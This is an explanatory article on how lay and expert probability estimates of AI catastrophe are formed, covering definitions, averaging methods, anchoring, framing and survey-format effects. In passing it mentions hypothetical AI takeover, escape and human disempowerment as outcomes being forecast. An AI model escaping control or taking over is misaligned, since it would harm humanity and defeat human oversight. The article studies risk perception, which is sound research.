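# How lay and expert probability estimates of AI catastrophe are formed and anchored

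## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster come from opinion polls, surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments and the public remarks of scientists and company executives. They differ enormously. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such disasters, gave a median of 25% for extinction or a permanent loss of human control before 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies prediction, asked college graduates to answer as "1 in X", their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 1 in 30 million. Graduates from the same sample had said 2% when they answered in percentages.

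Each of these is a stated probability, the number a person gives when asked how likely an event is, whether or not it reflects a settled belief. The informal name for a person's own number is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined it in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and for years it was shorthand among that forum's readers and some AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public. In October 2026, the economist and columnist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). People often quote a p(doom) without giving a date or defining doom.

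### Probability without a track record

Any probability of a disaster caused by AI is subjective, meaning that it expresses one person's degree of uncertainty. Nobody can work it out from a known mechanism, as a casino can with a roulette wheel, or from past cases, as an insurer can with fires. The usual way to give such a number a meaning is through betting. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of a sports fan who thinks team A has a 20% chance of winning, an estimate the fan can make even if the two teams have never played each other. For that fan, odds of 4 to 1 against team A are fair, because a one-pound bet would win four pounds one time in five and lose one pound the other four times, which comes out even.

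Critics doubt that a stated probability of extinction is meaningful. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with the chance of rain or of dying in a plane crash, which rests on physics or on long records. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, also wants people to drop the term, but argues that critics who make this kind of objection accept everyday probabilities with no better basis. This answers the objection that the number is meaningless, but is a weaker reply to the objection that nobody can check it. That problem is unusually severe for extinction, because anyone who bet on it and was right would not survive to collect.

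According to Harford, the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. With many forecasts, one can check whether events to which a person gives a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Extinction by 2100 is a single event, the deadline is more than 70 years away, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. Survival would be only weak evidence about which forecasts were better. A forecaster who said 1% gave survival a 99% chance, and one who said 60% gave it a 40% chance, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of about 2.5. It would barely distinguish between forecasts of 1% and 0.001%.

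Asking about smaller harms avoids part of the problem, because those show up sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The outcome will be known by then, but it is much less clear that forecasters with a good record on such questions would also be accurate about extinction.

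### Which outcome, by when, and on what condition

Extinction means that no humans, or almost none, are left. Catastrophe means that a large share of humanity dies, though the survivors may recover. FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses a threshold of roughly 10%. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control of their future, which can happen without any deaths. The philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment.

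Probability estimates vary greatly with the outcome being forecast. The XPT brought together domain experts, who work professionally on the risks in question, and superforecasters, who have top accuracy records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports their median probabilities of disasters from any cause by 2100. Experts gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

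Studies also define "catastrophe" differently, which can make their estimates look incompatible. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carried at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years. FRI set its threshold at the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. Its experts in 2026 gave AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even assuming rapid progress.

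People often state a p(doom) without defining doom. Barnard points out in *Taboo P(doom)* that two people can give the same number when one expects everyone to die and the other expects a slow disempowerment in which people live good lives. People can also give very different numbers while expecting much the same future. In a hypothetical example from a reader's comment under King's essay, Alice says 90%, thinking of disempowerment, and Bob says 5%, thinking of everyone being killed, but Bob also considers disempowerment about 95% likely. Giving a separate probability for each outcome avoids this confusion. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about 20% for an AI takeover and about 50% for humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

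A probability of AI catastrophe depends on the conditions it assumes and on its time horizon, since anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, so that by 2030 AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put that chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest of these estimates is 125 times the lowest, although the panel and the outcome are the same.

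Many people state a number on the condition that someone builds human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others state an overall number. The two are linked by a simple identity:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(doom if no AGI)

Someone might think that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and that doom has a 10% chance if it does and no chance otherwise. They could truthfully give their probability of doom as 10%, assuming AGI arrives by then, or as 4% overall. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed that people report the chance of AGI and the chance of doom given AGI separately.

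Two statements from autumn 2026 show how much the meaning of an estimate depends on its outcome, condition and time horizon. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. His warning led to explanatory coverage such as *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). In October the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a p(doom) of 50% if someone creates artificial superintelligence. The two statements could express the same view if both meant extinction and both researchers thought superintelligence somewhat more than 20% likely within the decade. Time horizons also get lost in retelling. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030.

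A stated probability is also ambiguous because someone asked "what is your p(doom)?" can honestly give either an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate, which already takes into account what other informed people think. In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered estimate.

### Percentages, odds and averages

A chance of 1%, a chance of 1 in 100 and odds of 99 to 1 against are the same probability. Discussions of these surveys often call the "1 in X" form "odds", which is imprecise but makes little difference when X is large. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1% is three orders of magnitude (a thousand times) larger than 0.001%, even though the two answers nearly coincide on a scale from 0 to 100.

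A factor-of-ten error is easier to interpret in odds than in percentages, because ten times 10% is 100%, or certainty. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 9, or about 53%, and dividing them by ten gives 1 to 90, or about 1.1%. An estimate of 10% that could be wrong by a factor of ten in odds either way therefore covers a wide but still informative range, from roughly 1% to 50%.

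Published headline figures are nearly always averages of many answers, and these answers vary so widely that the figure can depend more on the type of average than on what the respondents think. If five people answer 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 60%, the mean is about 14% and the median is 1%.

The median is the middle of the five answers when ranked, here 1%. The mean is their sum, 71.101, divided by five, or about 14.2%. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. In percent, the product is 0.06 and its fifth root is about 0.57%. For the same five answers, the mean is therefore about 25 times the geometric mean.

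Each average is sensitive to different people's answers. If the most worried person says 90% instead of 60%, the mean rises to 20.2%, the geometric mean rises slightly to 0.62%, and the median does not change. If the least worried person says 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.14%. A single answer of zero, which some XPT participants gave, makes the geometric mean zero. The median is the safest of the three for describing a typical respondent's view, but it does not show how widely the answers vary. The mean and median also differ in real survey data. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

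### What may lie behind a number

A respondent who answers "5%" may be reporting a belief they had already formed. Or they may have had no number in mind until they were asked, and came up with one on the spot from cues such as the percentage scale, an example in the instructions or last night's news. The answer may also be a social signal of which camp they belong to or how seriously they take the subject.

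The graduates whose median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million seem clearly to have formed their estimates when asked. It is harder to say whether specialists do the same. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that most of the tournament's experts already had considered views, so the format would affect them less. Another participant replied that the effect could still be large. The public's answers had moved by about six orders of magnitude, and if experts' answers moved by four, a median of 2% would become 1 in 500,000. Both were stating expectations, without measurements on experts. Even a considered view may not be a fixed number. *What is "p(doom)"?* allows that people's figures may change with whatever they happen to be thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new.

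The evidence for the social reading is mostly testimony. King describes a high p(doom) as an in-group signal and a conversation-starter among people worried about AI, in an essay labeled "complete speculation". Harford argues more broadly that people have always used forecasts as small talk, or to win attention and reputation. The social reading seems plausible for numbers that people announce under their own names, but less so for answers to an anonymous questionnaire, where the only audience is the researcher.

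An experimenter could separate these possibilities by changing something that carries no information about AI and seeing whether the answers change. For example, people could be randomly assigned to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", or be shown different example numbers. Answers made up on the spot should shift, while beliefs held beforehand should mostly stay the same. The experimenter could also tell some people that their answers are anonymous and others that their colleagues will see them. Only answers meant as signals should differ between these two groups. Asking the same people again a month later would help less, because anyone who has said "10%" on a podcast will probably repeat it, whether it began as a belief, a signal or a number made up on the spot.

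Mixed cases are likely, in which a person holds a real belief but improvises the number. Another commenter on the XPT announcement suggested that some people firmly believe AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and express that opinion as very different numbers depending on the question format. If so, changing the format should change the numbers but mostly preserve their order, so a person who ranks nuclear war above AI as a threat would do so in either format.

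The groups whose medians appear below did not all answer the same question. FRI collected the medians for the public and the superforecasters, and both concern only extinction. The researchers' median comes from Grace and colleagues; AI Impacts' *FAQ* on that survey series mentions a further round in 2024. The safety leaders answered before a summit on existential risk, and their question named no cause, so their 25% includes disasters unrelated to AI.

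| Group | Median | Year | Outcome asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (college graduates), in percentages | 2% | published 2023 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 |
| Public (college graduates), as "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | published 2023 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 |
| AI researchers | 5% | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI within 100 years |
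| AI safety leaders | 25% | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause |

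## Laboratory experiments on how people put numbers on rare events

For half a century, psychologists have changed details that should not matter and recorded how much people's estimates shift. Most of their questions had a known answer, such as how many Americans die of botulism in a year, so they could also measure error. None of these experiments asked about AI. They show which way an influence pushes an estimate, and sometimes how far, but they cannot show that a particular estimate of AI catastrophe is too high or too low, because nobody knows the right answer.

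### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's numerical estimates to stay close to a number they saw beforehand. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by adjusting up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in a group that started from 10 and 45 in a group that started from 65, although everyone could see that the starting number came from a wheel. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

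Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number, move in the right direction and stop too early. They supported this with an experiment that gave participants no starting number. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. They had time for only a few multiplications before guessing the rest, and the first few steps give a larger result in the descending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

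Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a rival explanation in 1997, based on selective recall. Someone who considers whether the figure is above or below 65% briefly supposes it is about 65%. Facts that fit this idea come to mind, such as the number of African countries, and shape the estimate. People who adjust too little should adjust further, but if the anchor has affected which evidence they recall, they need to look for reasons why it might be wrong. The wheel result fits either explanation, while the multiplication result fits adjustment better because the students had no facts about the product to recall.

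Anchoring has replicated well. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues published the Many Labs project, which retested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples of participants, and anchoring was among the strongest.

Estimates of AI risk differ by many orders of magnitude, as do the yearly death tolls that people estimated in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers told one group that 50,000 Americans die in motor vehicle accidents each year and another that 1,000 die by electrocution. Both figures were roughly true. Each group then estimated the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. The first group gave higher figures for 34 of the 41 causes on the list. For botulism, which killed about two people a year, the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 379 in the first group and 88 in the second. For smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United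 States since 1949, the averages were 88 and 37. The two groups nearly agreed about cancer, at roughly 48,000 and 44,000.

Anchoring would move an estimate of AI catastrophe toward whatever number the respondent saw last, whether that was a scientist's 10% or a one-in-a-million example in the instructions. A fourfold shift, as with botulism, could turn 1% into 4%, but it could not by itself explain the gap between 2% and 1 in 30 million.

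When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this partly to anchoring on one's best guess, and report it in both sophisticated and naive subjects, so expertise offers limited protection. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that anchoring persisted despite careful questionnaire design, and they recommend correcting the answers statistically.

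### Rare deaths and vivid deaths

In another experiment from the 1978 study, Lichtenstein and colleagues gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American, and by what factor. They usually picked correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but some errors were large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes, and the students on average thought accidents were 25 times as common as strokes.

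People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. In the group that had heard the motor vehicle figure, estimates switched from too high to too low at a true frequency of about 800 deaths a year. People also overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, compared with quiet ones of similar frequency, such as asthma and diabetes.

The second pattern fits Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Lichtenstein and colleagues checked a local newspaper over 184 days and found that it reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. The amount of news coverage helped predict which causes of death people overestimated.

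In one test, explaining to people how publicity and ease of imagination distort such judgments made almost no difference. The researchers showed participants earlier answers that were badly wrong and asked for better ones. Participants who had also read the explanation improved on the earlier answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who had not.

Being well informed helped slightly. The League members, whom the researchers regarded as among the best-informed citizens in the community, picked the more common cause 77% of the time, against 71% for the students. They were not significantly better than the students at judging how many times more common it was. Neither group was expert in mortality statistics, so the comparison is weak evidence of how specialists would perform.

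Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that these biases would be at least as strong for hazards without good statistics, such as recombinant DNA research. The tendency to overestimate rare events would raise estimates of AI catastrophe if the true probability is small, but people disagree about whether it is. Availability could raise or lower estimates, because films and news stories about hostile machines make an AI disaster easier to picture, while the absence of any past case makes it harder. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an expedition, which seems very dangerous when someone vividly describes many possible mishaps, and too safe when the real dangers are hard to imagine.

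Asking people about a remote event may raise the probability they give it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a proposal for better forecasting tournaments, describes tiny probability estimates as unstable. People give too much weight to a near-zero chance when a question draws their attention to it, and otherwise tend to ignore it. If this applies to AI, survey answers could overstate the probability that respondents ordinarily give to extinction.

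### Detailed stories and many routes

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less likely, since more things must then be true, but people often judge the detailed version more likely. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on AI risk, describes a test in which professional analysts made it. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario required an invasion as well as the suspension.

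People make the opposite mistake when an event can happen in many ways. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of these events to bet on:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Drawing a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

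Most people preferred the seven-in-a-row bet to the single draw, and the single draw to the at-least-one bet, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people anchor on the chance of success on any one draw. For the seven-in-a-row bet, they start from 90% and come down too little. For the at-least-one bet, they start from 10% and go up too little. The same error would make people too confident that a long plan will succeed, and would make them underestimate the chance of failure in a nuclear reactor, where any one of many components can break.

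Which error applies to AI depends on how a person pictures the danger. Someone who imagines one particular takeover, including the company, the escape and the weapon, is likely to overestimate the chance of that story. This is a problem for any estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument. People are likely to underestimate the chance that at least one thing goes badly wrong when they think of many separate things that could.

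### Listing the ways an event could happen

Support theory, set out by Tversky and Koehler in *Support Theory* (1994), explains why the wording of an event changes its judged probability. On this theory people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. When a person weighs a hypothesis A against an alternative B, the judged probability of A is

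P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support. Listing the parts of a hypothesis, which psychologists call unpacking, generally increases its support. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but the longer version reminds people of cases they would otherwise have overlooked.

Suppose a respondent's support is 2 for "AI causes human extinction" and 98 for "AI does not cause human extinction". The judged probability of extinction is then 2%. If the question listed ways AI could cause extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, a war between autonomous weapons and a takeover by machines, total support for extinction might rise to 6, and the answer would become 6/104, or about 5.8%. If the question instead listed ways humanity could survive, and this doubled support for survival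 to 196 while support for extinction stayed at 2, the answer would fall to about 1%.

Tversky and Koehler confirmed both directions in experiments. They also found that when people judge several parts of an event separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole event. This gap was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. Asking how many out of 1,000 cases would end badly should therefore reduce the gap, although for a one-off event such as extinction it is unclear what the 1,000 cases would be.

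For extreme risks, Karger and colleagues recommend checking whether forecasts of the parts agree with the forecast of the whole. For example, a forecaster may give a lower probability to war in the next three years than their separate forecasts for each year imply. Karger and colleagues want even experienced forecasters to practise avoiding this inconsistency, because careful judges can be erratic with probabilities near zero. This recommendation is a precaution and does not show how much expertise or practice helps.

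### The pull toward an equal split

The number of categories in a question can change people's probability estimates, even when none of the categories describes the event in more detail. Someone who knows nothing about ten contestants might give each a 10% chance of winning. This default of equal chances is called an ignorance prior. This prior depends on how the question divides the possibilities, and the resulting shift in people's estimates is called partition dependence.

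Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, illustrate partition priming with a question about the weather. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. Asking how likely it is that next week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. The event is the same, but the default, an equal share for each possibility, is 1/2 under the first wording and 1/7 under the second. In the original 2003 experiments by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, 49% of answers were exactly the equal share when the wording suggested many possibilities, compared with 19% when it suggested two. The effect persisted when people had relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, they gave a job candidate a median 40% chance of success when the wording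 suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested many.

Ding and Feldman repeated four of the experiments with 603 Americans. Most of the results held up, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support in one of the original questions or in an experiment where people chose between options for a real reward.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people begin with equal probabilities and then adjust them too little to reflect what they believe. This is anchoring again, with the equal split as the anchor. A simple formula captures the idea:

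judged p = w(1/n) + (1 − w)b

Here n is the number of categories in the question, w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull toward an equal split among them, and b is the probability the person would give without that pull. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of the same general form, which combines the support for an event with a prior belief that all the events are equally likely.

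A person who believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% would answer 15.7% if w were 0.3 and there were two categories. The equal split contributes 0.3 × 50%, or 15 percentage points, and the belief contributes 0.7 × 1%, or 0.7 points. With five categories, the equal share is 20%, so the split contributes 6 points and the answer is 6.7%. The value of w is only for illustration, but the table shows how the same pull toward an equal split would affect people with different beliefs.

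| Belief | Two categories | Five categories | Ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.7% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 22% | 13% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 38% |

A yes-or-no question would thus raise the answers of people who think catastrophe is unlikely. A question that asks people to divide 100% among five outcomes would raise answers below 20% and lower those above it. Even if w is only 0.1, a belief of 0.1% becomes an answer of about 5% to a yes-or-no question. The median AI researcher also answered 5%, which could reflect either a belief of 0.1% shifted toward 50% or an actual belief of 5%.

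In the studies by Fox and Clemen, this bias was weaker among people who knew more about the topic, although leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes eliciting probabilities, still showed it. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a mathematical model of how people form such judgments, offers a reason why knowledge would reduce the bias. In the model, a person draws a limited number of examples from memory and combines them with a neutral starting assumption, which has more influence when there are fewer examples. Specialists in AI risk know far more of the relevant arguments than the public does, but neither group has seen AI cause an extinction, so it is hard to predict how much the specialists' knowledge would reduce their bias.

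### When 50% means "I don't know"

In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) concluded that some people who answer 50% are using "fifty-fifty" in its everyday sense of having no idea, rather than judging an event as likely as not. Researchers had noticed a suspicious spike of answers at exactly 50 in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin traced the spike to questions that let people give any number from 0 to 100, and it disappeared when they offered a scale with explicit options instead.

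People who answer 50% because they have no idea would raise the average estimate of AI catastrophe, as long as most other people's estimates are below 50%. If 90 people say 1% and ten people with no idea say 50%, the mean is 5.9%, almost six times the estimate of everyone with an opinion, while the median is still 1%. A large gap between the mean and the median can therefore result partly from how the question is asked, although a minority who really do expect disaster would produce the same gap.

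A follow-up question can help to separate 50% answers that are real estimates from those that mean "don't know". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. The researchers expected 50% to mean "don't know" especially often among people with little education or skill with numbers. If so, the problem should be smaller in surveys of AI researchers than in public polls. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, explored ways of correcting the answers afterwards by redistributing the excess 50% answers across the scale. Any such correction requires an assumption about what those people would have estimated.

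### Percentages, ratios and magnified scales

Two ways of asking for the same belief can give different answers even when neither is confusing. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. They asked one group for values that it thought had only a 10% chance of being on the wrong side of the truth. They then showed the group's median values to other people and asked for the odds. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1, a 25% chance. The first group underestimated, giving 10% to outcomes that happened 24% of the time, and the second overestimated, giving an average of 34% to outcomes that happened 26% of the time. When two ways of asking about AI produce different probabilities, the difference does not show which is closer to the truth, and the truth may lie between them.

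An ordinary percentage scale leaves little room for small risks. Someone who answers in whole numbers must choose between 0% and 1%, so they cannot distinguish 1 in 200 from 1 in 2 million. Each step on a logarithmic scale is a factor of ten, which gives small risks as much space as large ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues printed such a scale, running from 1 to 1,000,000, to show participants what kinds of ratios they could give. The participants' ratios were still far too small when the two causes of death differed greatly in frequency. Strokes killed about 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average ratio was 106.

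When the researchers asked people to compare how often words appear in English, the ratios people gave were not too small even for very unequal pairs, so large numbers in themselves were not the problem. People have read vast amounts of English but seen few deaths, so their experience may matter more than the scale they answer on. Nobody has experience of AI extinction, so a scale with more room for small numbers would let people make finer distinctions but would not make those distinctions accurate.

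Some scales instead enlarge the low-probability end. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) compared ways of answering in a nationally representative Dutch sample. People who marked their answer on a visual scale answered "50%" less often than people who typed a number, whether the scale was plain or had a magnifier.

The choice of scale could greatly raise or lower an estimate of AI catastrophe. The middle of a percentage scale is 50%, while the middle of a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million is 1 in 10,000. People who make up an answer by looking for a reasonable place on the scale would therefore give very different numbers. This may help explain why college graduates gave such a low median for extinction when they answered as "1 in X". It is less clear how much the scale influences specialists. Karger and colleagues propose that even experienced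 professionals should practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before they forecast real catastrophes.

### Biases as an argument about global risks

Yudkowsky's chapter applies many of these findings to global catastrophes, and some suggest that people underestimate the danger. He cites research on flood plains, where people who remember only small floods treat them as an upper limit on what can happen. People could make the same mistake about extinction because humanity has survived every disaster so far. The conjunction fallacy can also make people feel too safe, because detail makes a story about containing a crisis seem more likely than it is, just as it does for a story of doom.

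He also warns against using the research to dismiss opponents, because a critic can always find some known bias that an unwelcome idea resembles. He asks critics to show that a claim is factually wrong before they give psychological reasons why someone believes it. By that standard, a critic can't reject a 20% estimate of AI catastrophe just by saying that the person has watched too many films, or a 0.01% estimate just by saying that the person is swayed by the lack of a precedent.

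## Surveys of the public and the effect of the answer format

The clearest evidence that the answer format can greatly change the public's estimates comes from a survey of 912 college graduates that FRI ran alongside its 2022 tournament. FRI recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most were from the UK or the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote an account of the tournament with FRI.

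When the graduates answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director recalled wondering whether the institute could simply have asked random people on the internet.

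FRI then went back to the same sample with a different question. It first listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each disaster. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Dividing the old medians by the new ones gives the size of the change:

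Any cause: 0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

AI: 0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

The ratio between the two medians changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when the graduates answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered as "1 in X". They may therefore have had a rough and fairly stable sense of how the dangers compare, without having a number in mind for either.

### Format or examples

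FRI changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which change lowered the estimates. The table gives the median estimate for AI-caused extinction expected in each of four versions of the survey if only the format mattered, and if only the examples mattered.

| Answer format | Examples | Expected median if only the format matters | Expected median if only the examples matter |
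|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | None | 2% | 2% |
| Percentage | Ten, some very rare | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| "1 in X" | None | 1 in 30 million | 2% |
| "1 in X" | Ten, some very rare | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |

FRI ran the versions in the top and bottom rows, where the two explanations predict the same answers. Randomly assigning people to all four versions could distinguish between the explanations. If both influences matter, the medians in the middle rows should fall between 2% and 1 in 30 million.

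Random assignment would also remove the difference in order between FRI's two surveys, where the "1 in X" question came second. Someone who has already answered 2% and is then asked again with a list of tiny probabilities may conclude that the researchers thought 2% was too high.

In an online discussion of the results, one participant proposed an experiment to test whether the answer format or the examples had more influence. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would see only fairly common events written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 6 for one face of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. The "1 in X" group should still give lower estimates of extinction than the percentage group if the format matters more, and higher ones if the examples matter more.

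Another participant expected the format to matter more, because people are used to seeing each format in different contexts. They hear "1 in a million" about lotteries, and percentages mostly about subjects such as elections, where the chances are usually between 5% and 95%. Research on how people read risks also suggests that the format itself has some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a risk generally seems smaller to people as a percentage, such as 5%, than as a frequency, such as 1 in 20 people. Someone expressing the same slight worry in both formats would therefore give a smaller probability as "1 in X", and FRI's estimates did differ in that direction. But this research concerns numbers that people read, whereas the graduates had to produce their own. The research also gives no reason to expect a 600,000-fold difference.

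There is some direct evidence that the examples affect people's answers. FRI later repeated the question without the rarest examples, and Karger says that several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. He thinks they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may have used the lowest available number to say that the risk is very low. If they did the latter, "1 in 30 million" means little more than "extremely unlikely", and it would be a mistake to use it in a cost-benefit calculation. The same goes for 2%, which is close to the bottom of a scale of whole percentages.

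### Whether experts would move as far

As of September 2024, FRI had not tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee expected both groups to be less affected than the public because they are more used to reasoning with probabilities. The employee said that the staff had considered many framing effects when they designed the tournament but had spent little time on this one, and that its size surprised them.

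Researchers can test which answer format produces more accurate estimates by asking about rare events whose frequency they know. Karger suggests asking different groups, each using a different format, for the chance that lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone. In 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind for FRI. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not know whether the differences would persist. A format that makes people more accurate about lightning would be a sensible choice for questions about AI, but it can correct only errors in how people express small probabilities, and they could still be wrong about whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is small.

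### Typed answers and lists of options

Older surveys about extinction from any cause had already produced very different numbers. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in which people chose the probability of human extinction within 50 years from a list. Six of the 18 options were below 1%. The studies' medians ranged from 1% down to 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million. The studies with the highest and lowest medians used identical wording, and each had more than 200 participants.

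The medians of two similar groups can differ by a factor of 100,000 when opinions divide into two clusters. Suppose that about half of the respondents choose 1% or more, and the other half choose one of the smallest options. The median then falls in whichever cluster is slightly larger, and a handful of people can move it from one to the other. FRI's sample was much bigger, which makes such a shift less likely to happen by chance, but the drop in its median may still exaggerate how far a typical graduate's estimate moved.

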